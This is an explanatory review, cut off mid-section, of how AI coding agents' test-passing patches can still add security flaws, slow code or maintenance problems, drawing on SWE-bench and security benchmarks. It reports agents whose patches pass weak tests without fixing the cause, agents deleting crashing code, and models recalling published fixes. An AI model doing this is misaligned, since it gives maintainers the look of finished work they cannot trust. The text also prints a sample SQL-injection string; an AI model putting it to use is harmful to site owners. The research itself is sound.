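# Security, performance and maintainability regressions in AI agents' code patches that pass their tests

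## What does a passing test suite show about an agent's patch, and what does it miss?

An AI coding agent is a language model that reads a software project's files, runs commands and edits the code on its own to produce a change, called a patch. Most public scores for coding agents depend only on whether the project's automated tests pass with the patch in place, and developers of agents often use the same check as the reward in training. An automated test is a small program that runs part of the software on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. Such tests catch wrong results but mostly don't check how the code reaches a result, so a patch can pass all of them and still open a security hole, slow the program down or leave code that the next programmer will struggle to change.

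Much of the research on these regressions uses the SWE-bench benchmark or one derived from it. How SWE-bench grades a patch explains much of what a pass can and cannot show.

### How a SWE-bench task works

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a written bug report or feature request) and edited the project's test files, since a developer who fixes a bug often adds a test for it. The edits to test files became the task's tests, and the other edits became the reference patch, which other papers call the "gold" patch.

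To check that each task was usable, the tests were run on the old code and again after the reference patch was applied. The two runs also divide the tests into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they check whether the issue is resolved. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and check behaviour that the fix should not change. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, in a project of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines.

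The agent receives the issue text and a snapshot of the repository from before the human fix, but never sees the tests that will grade its patch. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes a typical set-up in *SWE-bench Verified*, an account of its own runs: a bare Linux container, a command line, tools for viewing and editing files, and no network. Epoch AI also deletes the project's later history, which contains the human solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) recounts how containers for SWE-bench, and later for its successor SWE-Bench Pro, leaked future commits that included the fix.

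Once the agent has handed in its patch, the grading program

1. resets the repository to the snapshot and installs the software,
2. applies the test edits from the human pull request,
3. applies the agent's patch,
4. runs the test files that the human pull request touched, and
5. reads the log and looks up the result of every listed test.

Write $F$ for the fail-to-pass tests, $P$ for the pass-to-pass tests, and let $s(t)$ be 1 if test $t$ passes and 0 if it fails or is missing from the log. The verdict on the patch is

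$$\text{resolved} = \prod_{t \in F \cup P} s(t)$$

If any listed test fails, the product is 0. The resolved rate reported on leaderboards is the average of this product over all tasks. The patch's length, the program's running time and the code's security affect the rate only if one of the listed tests depends on them.

### A patch that passes

Take an invented case. A library's website has a public search box for authors. An issue reports that a search for "LE GUIN" finds nothing, although the catalogue holds two books by Le Guin. An agent hands in this function:

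```python
def find_books(db, author):
    author = _tidy(author)        # pasted copy of text.normalize()
    rows = db.execute(
        f"SELECT id, title FROM books WHERE lower(author) = '{author}'"
    ).fetchall()
    found = []
    for row in rows:
        for book in found:        # is it in the list already?
            if book["id"] == row["id"]:
                break
        else:
            found.append(row)
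    return found
```

The fail-to-pass test fills a database with three books and checks that a search for "LE GUIN" returns two titles. The pass-to-pass tests check, among other things, that a search for an unknown author still returns an empty list. The patch passes all of these tests, so it is marked "resolved".

The old code sent the author's name to the database separately from the query, so the database could only treat it as a name. The new code pastes whatever the visitor typed into the query itself. Someone who types `x' or '1'='1` gets the whole catalogue, and a more careful attacker might read other tables, such as the one with readers' addresses. No test fails, because every test searches for an ordinary name. (An author called O'Brien would have broken the new query by accident, since the apostrophe ends the quoted text too early. The test database has no O'Brien.)

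The inner loop checks for duplicates to remove, but there can't be any because every book has its own `id`. For $n$ matching books it makes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. That is one comparison for the two books in the test and about 200 million for a national library with 20,000 entries under "Anonymous". The test compares titles and doesn't measure running time. Even if it did, three books in the database would be too few to reveal the slowdown.

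`_tidy` duplicates `text.normalize()`, a helper function that the project already had. The two currently behave identically, so no test of behaviour can distinguish them. If a developer later improves `text.normalize()` to ignore accents, author search, which uses `_tidy`, will be the only part of the site that doesn't get the improvement.

A better, shorter patch would have kept the old safe query, compared lower-case names and called the existing helper. SWE-bench would score both patches 1, but a maintainer who saw both would merge the shorter one and send the other back.

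### What engineers mean by security, efficiency and maintainability

The usual terms for software quality come from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard whose 2023 edition lists nine quality characteristics. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on the quality of AI-written code, applies four of them to source code. Tests measure one of the four, functional suitability, which for source code means correctness. The library patch has problems with the other three.

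Security is software's ability to protect its data and withstand attack. Researchers usually classify security weaknesses by type, using a public numbered list called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The pasted query is CWE-89, SQL injection. Performance efficiency concerns the time and resources a program needs, which Kadam measures as running time and memory relative to a reference solution. Maintainability is how easily the people responsible for a program can understand and change it. Kadam judges it by naming, structure, complexity, documentation and "code smells", which are patterns, such as duplicated code, that tend to signal later problems.

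A non-functional regression is a loss of security, speed, memory efficiency or maintainability that a patch causes. Maintainability is the hardest of these to measure. Reviewers can test whether an attack works, and they can usually settle questions about speed by timing the code, but the harm from a copied helper function depends on changes that nobody has made yet.

### Fixes that were wrong all along

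Non-functional regressions are easy to confuse with a more familiar problem, patches that behave incorrectly but pass every available test because the tests are too weak to expose the error. Researchers in automated program repair call these "overfitting" patches. Martinez and Franch (2026), who use this definition in *What's in a Benchmark?*, point out that software engineering papers usually separate them from correct patches, while papers for an AI audience tend to report only that the tests passed.

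*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a plotting library. The issue required a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in either input, x or y. The original test removed values from x and y in the same rows. One agent's patch dropped missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the remaining lengths differed. The lengths always matched in the test, so the patch passed, but the function crashes when a value is missing from x alone. The reference patch handles this case by dropping any row with a missing value.

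Yu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests, ran them on both the reference patches and the agents' patches, and reviewed by hand the cases where the results differed. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, as well as faults in the grading program's log reader, which sometimes mistook a line of description for a test's name and so missed the real result. Correcting both problems exposed 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had marked as passed, and changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on one of its two main leaderboards and 40.9% on the other.

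Published rates of wrong fixes among test-passing patches were measured on particular systems that are no longer current. For SWE-agent running GPT-4, a leading combination in 2024, *SWE-Bench+* compared successful patches with the developers' own by hand and classed 24.70% as suspicious, meaning that weak tests had passed an incorrect, incomplete or irrelevant fix. In another 33.47%, the issue or its comments had revealed the solution. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined three later systems that resolved between 53% and 62% of their tasks. Step 4 of the grading runs only the test files that the human developer touched, so the study ran all the developers' tests in each repository. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches then failed, with a range of 7.2% to 8.4%.

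That 7.8% is a lower bound, since it relies on tests that already existed. Wang and colleagues also asked a language model to write tests that would pass with the reference patch and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. They found such a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference doesn't necessarily mean the agent's patch is wrong, because an issue often allows more than one reasonable behaviour. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. Extrapolating from the certain cases, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

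Of the 22 wrong patches, six fixed only part of the issue, and eleven did what the issue asked but broke something else. One of those eleven was for the algebra library SymPy, which rejected points with real coordinates as imaginary when automatic evaluation was switched off. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also allowed points that do have imaginary coordinates.

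Stronger models still produce wrong patches that pass the tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that one in five "solved" SWE-bench patches fails strengthened tests. Its analysis of 100 rejected patches attributes 46% to faulty logic and 29% to incomplete fixes. The earlier 7.8% figure came from running tests the projects already had, which is a less strict check than writing new tests to catch bad patches, so the difference between the two figures does not show a trend.

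All of these are functional failures, including the SymPy patch, where the reported bug did go away. Another test of ordinary behaviour would expose each of them, and a benchmark's builders can add that test. In the library example, the search returns the right books despite the nested loop and the copied helper, so no number of additional tests that compare returned titles would reveal either fault. The unsafe query is a less clear-cut case, since a test with a hostile search term would catch it, but only if somebody thought to write one.

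Studies of non-functional regressions generally start from patches that passed the tests, so their samples include some patches, perhaps one in ten, perhaps more, that do not properly fix the issue.

### Worse than what?

To call a patch a regression is to compare it with something, and researchers have used three different things.

The obvious baseline is the code before the patch. Comparing the two shows whether the software used to be safer or faster, which is what a project's owner would want to know. But even an excellent patch may look like a small regression, whoever writes it, because a new feature adds lines and branches, and a correct calculation can take longer than the faulty one it replaces.

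Comparing the agent's patch with the reference patch allows for that, because the human developers had to solve the same problem. But it also ties the result to one solution, written by people who knew the project well and had reviewers, and who may have made mistakes. If both patches contain the same weakness, the comparison won't reveal it.

The remaining option is to compare a patch with other patches that pass the same tests, from other agents or from repeated runs of one agent. This is useful for choosing between models or candidate patches, but it doesn't show whether the group as a whole is any good.

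Suppose a function took 10 milliseconds before the issue was fixed. It takes 14 with the human-written reference patch, 15 with the agent's patch and 20 with the typical patch from other agents. With the agent's patch, the function takes 50% more time than before the fix, 7% more than with the reference patch and 25% less than with the typical patch from other agents. A paper that reports the first figure doesn't contradict one that reports the third, but the two figures can't be meaningfully averaged because they use different baselines.

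The choice of denominator can also make results misleading. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and 15 of those 60 patches have a security flaw. The conditional rate, the share of test-passing patches with a flaw, is 25%. The joint rate, the share of all tasks with a patch that passes and has no such flaw, is 45%. An agent that solves more tasks can improve its joint rate while its conditional rate stays the same or rises.

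Studies also use different instruments. Some attack the finished program, some measure its running time, and others run a static analyzer, which looks for defects in code without executing it. Kadam concludes that figures from such different instruments are not comparable, and so re-tested a set of methods under one protocol.

### When nearly every patch passes

Most recent studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 after 93 software developers had screened the original benchmark. The screening mainly removed tasks that were unfair to the agent because the issue text was vague or the tests rejected valid fixes. It was less effective at removing tasks whose tests accept bad fixes, and 26 of the tasks whose tests Yu and colleagues found inadequate had passed the screening.

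OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified on February 23, 2026, when the best published result was 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons other than saturation. First, in an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. One set of tests, for example, imports a function by a name that the issue never mentions. Second, the models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the tasks or of the human fixes from memory, and Gemini could do so when given only a task's identification number.

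Scores kept rising. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard with results up to September 1, has Claude Opus 5 in first place with 97.00%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.20%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated. The figures in OpenAI's audit imply that the company considered about 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written, yet Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in all, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It probably passed some of them by recalling the published fixes. Recall would also affect comparisons of quality, because a model that remembers the human patch may reproduce its strengths, and a comparison with that patch would then overstate the quality of the model's own work.

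SWE-Bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI had recommended, has had similar problems. Its leading pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests required details that the task never specified, while others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass.

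Even with perfect tests, a benchmark can show little difference between agents that pass nearly all of its tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 485 of the 500 Verified tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 482, so both patches passed on at least 467 tasks. On any of these, one patch may be a single safe line and the other may look like the library search, but the resolved rate would not reflect the difference.

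## How often do test-passing patches introduce security vulnerabilities?

Published rates range from under 1% to well over half. The low rates come from ordinary bug reports, most of which have little to do with security. Researchers found the high rates on tasks they chose because a programmer had already made a security mistake in the same task, or because the task was to repair one.

### Ordinary bug fixes

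Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for new vulnerabilities in patches for 21,294 SWE-bench issues. Of these, 2,294 were the benchmark's own tasks (the test set), and about 19,000 came from a training set. Earlier versions of the paper give different counts.

Human developers had written a fix for every issue. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, also wrote one for each, but not as an agent. It received the issue text and the files the developers had changed, and wrote new versions of those files without running anything. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, did the same for the test set. For agents, the study used existing public patches for the test set from OpenHands, SWE-agent, AutoCodeRover and HoneyComb. These frameworks give a language model tools and a procedure for fixing bugs, and at least three of them ran on Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

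To find vulnerabilities, the researchers ran three static analyzers, CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit, on each changed file before and after the patch, and kept only the new warnings. They then narrowed the set to files in which at least two of the three tools had reported new warnings. The first author read every new warning in those files, assuming that an attacker could control any input to the function concerned, and discarded a warning if the function checked or cleaned its input, or if the file was only a test or a throwaway script.

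The tools raised 1,440 new warnings on Llama's patches, of which 185 survived the vote and 135 also survived the reading. They raised almost as many on the developers' patches, 1,398, but only 17 survived the vote and 12 the reading. (The paper's separate counts for the three tools don't add up to these totals, so the raw numbers need some caution.) The elevenfold difference between Llama and the developers therefore depends heavily on the rule that two tools must agree. To check that rule, Sajadi and colleagues reread 60 of the warnings it had discarded and found that six pointed to newly added insecure code, four of them in developers' patches. The sample is too small to correct the totals, but it shows that the rule discards real flaws, perhaps more of the developers' than of the models'.

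| Source of patches | Issues | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Issues affected | Rate per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 | 0.62% |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 | 0.06% |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 | 0.48% |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 9 | 8 | 0.35% |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 | 0.17% |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 | 0.13% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 | 0.13% |
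| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 | 0.09% |
| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 | 0.09% |

OpenHands introduced 44 vulnerabilities, 22 times as many as the developers, but 35 of them were in just three issues, and its patch for one of those issues ran to more than 500,000 lines. Its patches introduced vulnerabilities in 11 issues and the developers' patches in 2, which is still a sizeable gap. The other three agents and GPT-5.4 nano were within two issues of the developers, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence that AI patches are less secure than people's on ordinary issues therefore comes mainly from OpenHands and from Llama, which wasn't an agent.

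The counts cover all patches, including the majority that failed their tests. The four agents resolved between 22% and 34% of the issues. OpenHands passed the tests on about 674 issues, so between zero and 1.6% of its passing patches were vulnerable, depending on how many of its 11 vulnerable patches were among them. For SWE-agent, which passed on about 776, the maximum is 0.5%. At these rates, the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would yield at most a handful of vulnerable patches, too few to rank agents.

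One of the OpenHands patches shows what a confirmed vulnerability looks like in this study. Django, a web framework, was producing invalid database queries when a project's validation rule included a sort order. The developers fixed it by removing the sort order before building the query, which took two lines. OpenHands bypassed Django's query builder and assembled the query by hand, with lines such as these:

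```python
conditions.append(f"{qn(field_name)} = %s")

sql = f"SELECT 1 FROM {table_name} WHERE {where_clause} LIMIT 1"
```

The patch still passes the values to be compared separately from the query, using `%s`, but it inserts the column names directly into the query text. Bandit and Semgrep both flagged this as SQL injection. In most projects a programmer writes the column names, so an attacker could exploit this only on a site that builds such rules from visitors' input. The study's reviewer assumed the worse case throughout and did not attack the patched programs, so "confirmed" here means that a person judged the weakness plausible.

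Vulnerable patches tended to touch more files, on average 1.72 against 1.25 for all of Llama's patches and 5.75 against 3.02 for SWE-agent's, although the SWE-agent figure rests on four patches. This link may partly come from the method, since a patch that changes more code gives two tools more chances to flag the same file. Llama's vulnerable patches contained fewer lines than its average patch. The issues behind the vulnerable patches were somewhat less likely to include a code sample (47% against 59%). Only 40% of the bug reports among them said what the software should have done, but this is hard to interpret without the same figure for the harmless patches. The project's size, complexity and number of contributors showed no clear relation to the number of vulnerabilities.

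### Silent failures in security tasks

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) defines a "silent failure" as a patch that passes its functional checks but is still insecure. It tested seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, on 150 Python tasks and obtained 1,030 valid runs. Unlike the SWE-bench issues, all of these tasks concerned security. Agents had to write a secure version of a short piece of insecure code in some tasks and fix a known vulnerability in a real project in the others.

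Each patch went through a check with four levels:

- L0: the code parses.
- L1: its imports work, its structure is right and it passes whatever tests come with the task.
- L2: Bandit reports no weakness of high severity.
- L3: a score for how exploitable the code looks stays below 15.

The score at the last level is

$$R = \sum_s w_s + \sum_j b_j\, c\, t_j + 10\,\delta - \min(2n,\,10)$$

Here $w_s$ is 2 to 4 points for each source of outside input in the patch, and $b_j$ is 6 to 12 points for each dangerous operation. The factor $c$ is 1.5 if the patch contains both and 1 otherwise, and $t_j$ is 1.3 if the operation matches the weakness the task is about. The term $\delta$ is 1 if the original flaw's pattern is still there, and $n$ is the number of kinds of protection the program recognises. For example, in a command-injection task, a patch that still passes data from a web request to the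 system's command line scores $4 + 10 \times 1.5 \times 1.3 + 10 = 33.5$. The score and Bandit only pick out candidates, and a person then reviewed every patch that passed L0 and L1 but failed L2 or L3.

One patch for a task of this type limited the input's length and renamed a few variables, but left the dangerous call in place. It passed because the tests contained only harmless inputs.

The review confirmed 170 silent failures, or 16.5% of all runs. In most of them the agent failed to remove a danger, either by leaving out a protection that the code needed (48.2%) or by adding an inadequate one (21.2%). In the remaining 30.6%, about 52 runs or 5% of the total, the agent introduced a new vulnerability. Bai and colleagues also report that the frameworks in which a second model reviews the code did not catch the confirmed cases. This is partly a result of counting only flaws in the final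 patch, which would exclude any that the reviewer had caught and repaired. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and the study does not show how a current model would do.

### Features that people first built insecurely

Users usually request a new feature by describing what it should do, without mentioning attackers. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark built around such requests. ("Vibe coding" means describing software to an agent in plain language and accepting the result with little review.) The benchmark has 186 tasks from Python projects and covers 79 types of weakness in the CWE list.

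Every task starts from a commit in which a project's developers repaired a vulnerability and added tests for it. The researchers went back to the version just before the repair, had an agent delete the entire vulnerable feature, and had another agent write a request for that feature which described only its function. The agent under evaluation then writes the feature anew. Its patch faces two sets of tests:

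- The functional tests are the ones the project had before the repair, 67 per task on average.
- The security tests are the ones that the developers added with the repair, 3.5 per task on average.

The benchmark included a task only if the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. People also read all the security tests and rewrote any that would have rejected a safe solution just because it differed from the developers' solution.

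One task asks for Django's password-checking function. When an account has no usable password, the safe version runs a fake check so that the response takes as long as usual. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that returns immediately for these accounts. It passes the functional tests because its results are correct, but an attacker who times the responses can work out which usernames exist.

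That combination of agent and model got the most features working. It passed the functional tests on 106 of the 186 tasks (57.0%), and on 22 tasks (11.8%) it passed the security tests as well. The other 84 working solutions, about 79% of those that worked, were insecure. Getting more features working did not bring greater security. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro passed the functional tests on about twice as many tasks as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.1% against 18.3%). But on the tasks that all four models in the study got working, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, averaged over three agent frameworks.

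The benchmark measures how often agents introduce vulnerabilities in tasks where human developers have done so before. These figures don't show that agents are worse than people, because all 186 tasks were chosen so that a human developer's earlier version was insecure. An agent that produced 22 secure solutions did better than those earlier versions, although it may have been helped by training data that included some of the publicly available repairs.

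#### When the request contains a hint

The instructions behind these results already included a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger forms of help with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In one, the agent first picked the weakness types that seemed relevant from the list, then wrote the code with them in mind. In the other, they named the weakness type the task was designed to test and instructed the agent to avoid it.

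| Help given | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Prompt names the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

Telling the agent the exact weakness led to six more secure solutions among 186 tasks, but three fewer working ones. When the agent had to guess, it listed an average of 7.2 types per task, though only about one applied, and still often missed the right one. Its guesses were somewhat better on the tasks it went on to solve securely. The extra attention to security also broke some solutions that had been correct and secure under the general reminder. The gains of five or six tasks are too small to establish which form of help is better. Even when told the exact weakness, this model still wrote insecure code in almost three quarters of its working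 solutions.

#### Current models

Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025. Kadam reran SusVibes in late 2026 on thirteen models, among them Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and reports that the frontier models produce working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. This figure is not directly comparable with 79.3%, because the two percentages have different denominators. In the earlier study, 84 solutions worked but were insecure, which is 79% of the 106 working solutions and 45% of all 186 tasks. Kadam's figure is a share of all tasks. For each frontier model, the share of tasks that passed the functional tests was 38.06 to 44.41 percentage points higher than the share that passed the security tests. The comparable change is therefore from 45% to between 38% and 44%.

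The conditional rate may have fallen further than that. With a gap of 41 points, 79% of a model's working solutions are insecure if it solves 52% of the tasks, but only 51% are if it solves 80%. Kadam also found that models with higher scores on general coding tasks solved more SusVibes tasks securely. If the secure share has grown while the gap has stayed about the same, a working solution from a current model is more likely to be secure than one from Claude 4 Sonnet was.

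A newer benchmark is less encouraging. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), by researchers at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, has 450 tasks in seven programming languages, derived from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, one task has the agent fill in a function, another has it write a whole file, and a third has it build the project's source code from scratch. The specifications never mention security. Six frontier agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1%, and the others did so on 16.4% to 24.7%. These figures imply that at least about 66% of each agent's working solutions were insecure. The best model avoided the same vulnerability in all three settings only 12% of the time.

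#### Copying what is already there

Agents read the surrounding code before they write, and they imitate it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same task in two copies of a repository that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was safe. It used 20 such pairs from five C and C++ projects, each at a spot where a real memory error had once occurred. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so newer models have this weakness too.

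The effect was much smaller when the existing code had less to do with the task. In a second experiment, agents built 96 small web services next to other services that they did not need. Insecure neighbouring services lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbouring services, and secure ones raised it. Agents copied more flaws when told to follow the existing style and fewer when warned to be careful with existing code, but they still copied some.

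Sun and colleagues then showed agents their own vulnerable code and asked them to look for bugs. The agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases, so most of the time they had written a flaw they were able to recognise. When asked why they had written the code that way, they pointed to a similar flaw elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence on its own, but here it is consistent with the comparison between the two copies.

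### Patches meant to repair a vulnerability

In repair tasks, the test is often an attack on the program. For example, someone who reports a memory error in a C program usually attaches an input that makes the program crash, and many benchmarks accept a patch if that input no longer causes a crash. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this check misses by testing 11 agents on 213 repair tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Each agent received the repository, the crashing input and the crash report.

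To make the tasks hard, the researchers kept only vulnerabilities whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, which are the ones that were running when the program failed. They also moved each old vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it to keep agents from reciting the published fix. Recitation is a risk because, on an earlier benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches were nearly the same as the developers'.

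Each patch was graded using fuzzing, which automatically generates large numbers of new inputs. These were sorted by their effect on the vulnerable program and on a version with a carefully checked reference patch. Inputs that crash only the vulnerable program were used to test whether the agent's patch had removed the vulnerability. For inputs that are harmless to both, the agent's version should produce the same output as the reference version, without any new memory errors. The agent's version also had to pass the project's own tests.

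Averaged over the agents, 83.1% of the patches stopped the original crash, but agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks by the full standard. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 207 of the 213 tasks and met the full standard in 126. Of the 81 patches in between,

- 33 left a program that still crashed on a related input, and
- 48 stopped all the known crashes but changed what the program did with harmless inputs or broke one of its tests.

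The vulnerability thus remained in 16% of the patches that had passed the original check. On average, 95.7% of the patches caused no new memory errors on harmless inputs. Failed repairs in this benchmark typically leave the original vulnerability partly unfixed or damage a feature, and seldom introduce a new vulnerability.

A repair of mruby, a small implementation of Ruby, in the earlier benchmark shows how a patch can stop a crash without fixing its cause. When a Ruby call has many arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array, and the interpreter reads them from there. Because of a wrong constant, the compiler sometimes failed to pack them, and the interpreter then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array. The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check, at the place where the crash had occurred, that the value was an array.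 This stops the reported crash, but other routines that read arguments have no such check and still fail. If the first argument happens to be an array itself, it passes the check, and the program continues with the wrong arguments and reports no error.

Adding a check of this sort near the crash was the most common failing, accounting for 41 of the 81 Codex patches. Some agents went further and deleted the code that crashed. One eliminated an overflow in a network analysis tool by removing the whole block that extracted information from encrypted connections. Raising the spending limit per task from $5 to $25 only increased the best agent's share of solved tasks from 59.2% to 61.5%.

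When Shen and colleagues manually reviewed patches that met the full standard, they found that 7.1% of the Codex ones still left the cause of the vulnerability partly in place. The standard could also have been too strict, rejecting acceptable patches because they behave differently from the reference. They checked the 18 Codex patches that had failed only the comparison of outputs and found that none fixed the vulnerability.

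Lower figures come from 1Password, which sells password and security software. In its *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly tried to repair six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in programs such as Linux and Chrome. After excluding 400 attempts in which a model had looked for the official fix, the company classified 6,080 patches. Of these, 26.0% were clean repairs, 20.1% fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed how the program behaved, and 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, introduced a new one, or both.

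Some prompts deliberately included false information to imitate a mistaken bug report. The share of clean patches was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. The six thousand patches cover only six vulnerabilities, and results varied widely among them. 1Password chose these six because they were so recent that their fixes were probably not in the models' training data. Each also needed changes in several places for a complete fix. 1Password relays criticism that its default settings and cost limits may have held the models back. The 26% average is therefore weak evidence about repairs in general. The drop from 31% to 15% is more informative because it compares the same models on the same six vulnerabilities.

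### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Tasks | How it detects a flaw | Insecure, share of all tasks or runs | Insecure, share of patches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sajadi and colleagues, agents only | Ordinary issues | Two of three analyzers, then a person | 0.1–0.5% | At most 1.6% |
| Bai and colleagues | Insecure code to be made safe | Analyzer or risk score, then a person | 16.5% | At least 16.5% |
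| Zhao and colleagues, best agent | Features once built insecurely | Developers' security tests | 45% | 79% |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | Code with a known past vulnerability | Hidden security tests | 49–75% | 66–82% |
| Shen and colleagues, best agent | Memory errors to be repaired | New crashing inputs | 15% | 16% |

(The ranges for *Last Secure Code Benchmark* are the widest that its published figures allow. For the repair benchmark, "passed" means that the original crash had stopped, and patches that only changed the program's behaviour don't count as insecure.)

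The choice of tasks probably matters most. Every SusVibes task contains a known trap, whereas most bug reports contain none. Suppose that 1% of ordinary issues contained such a trap and that an agent fell into it 45% of the time. The agent would then write vulnerable patches for 0.45% of all issues, which is close to what the analyzers found for OpenHands. The 1% is made up, but the example shows that the same agent could produce both results. A team that mostly fixes display bugs should expect a rate near the low figures, and a team that builds login pages should expect one nearer the high figures.

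The figures also differ because the studies detect vulnerabilities in different ways. Static analyzers flag operations known to be dangerous, so they miss other flaws and give figures that are too low. An analyzer would probably have passed the insecure password function, which contains only an early return and no such operation. The developers' own security test caught it, but that test checks for only one flaw, so the SusVibes figures are too low as well. Only the rule applied by the reviewer of the SWE-bench patches, that an attacker controls every input, can make the figures too high, because it can count a harmless line as a vulnerability.

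The repair benchmark offers the cleanest comparison between models because GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both ran in the same framework, OpenHands. Tested only on the reported attack, the two performed almost equally, with GPT-5 stopping the original crash in 96.2% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 98.1%. Among those patches, however, 27% of GPT-5's still crashed on a related input, compared with 17% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

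## Do test-passing patches make programs slower?

Patches that pass their tests usually differ in speed from the fix the project's own developers wrote by only a fraction of one per cent. Three of the four leading models tested in August 2026 wrote patches that ran very slightly faster than the developers' on average. A few patches, however, took twice as long to run as another correct fix for the same issue, or far longer.

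These results come from *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compared correct patches for 262 issues. Measuring a program's speed requires a workload, meaning something for the program to do while it is timed. SWE-bench doesn't include workloads, and writing one for every task would take a lot of work. But every task has a fail-to-pass test, which runs the code that the fix changes, so Peng and colleagues ran that test thousands of times on each patch and recorded how long it took.

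### Timing a patch with the benchmark's own tests

They started with 1,000 issues, 500 from SWE-bench Verified and 500 from SWE-bench-Live, a similar benchmark that keeps adding newer issues. Three filters removed most of them:

- 368 issues had more than one fail-to-pass test, and a combined reading would have hidden what each test contributed.
- 87 had a test that could not run reliably on its own or many times in a row. Some tests leave rows in a database, for example, and the next run collides with them.
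- 206 had a test that used the disk or the network, whose speed varies so much that it would drown out differences in computation.

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max each attempted to fix the remaining 339 issues, using a lightweight version of SWE-agent. The researchers added the developers' patch for each issue, then counted patches that differed only in comments or layout as one. That left 262 issues with at least two different correct patches. On 38 of these, the four models and the developers wrote five different fixes.

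A single run of a unit test is too short to time accurately, so the measurement uses two loops. In the inner loop, one process warms up and then runs the test repeatedly while a counter adds up the computation used. Each issue has its own number of repetitions (median about 16,000), enough for the fastest patch to run for four to eight seconds. Every patch for an issue uses the same number, so it cancels out in comparisons. The outer loop repeats this in five fresh processes, because speed can vary slightly between processes for reasons unrelated to the patch.

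Peng and colleagues recorded both the number of instructions the processor executed and the elapsed time. The instruction count hardly changes when the processor's clock speeds up or slows down, or when another program competes for the processor. Elapsed time is noisier but includes delays that the instruction count doesn't, such as waiting for data from memory. To limit the noise, Peng and colleagues gave each issue four processor cores that no other program could use.

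### Telling a difference from noise

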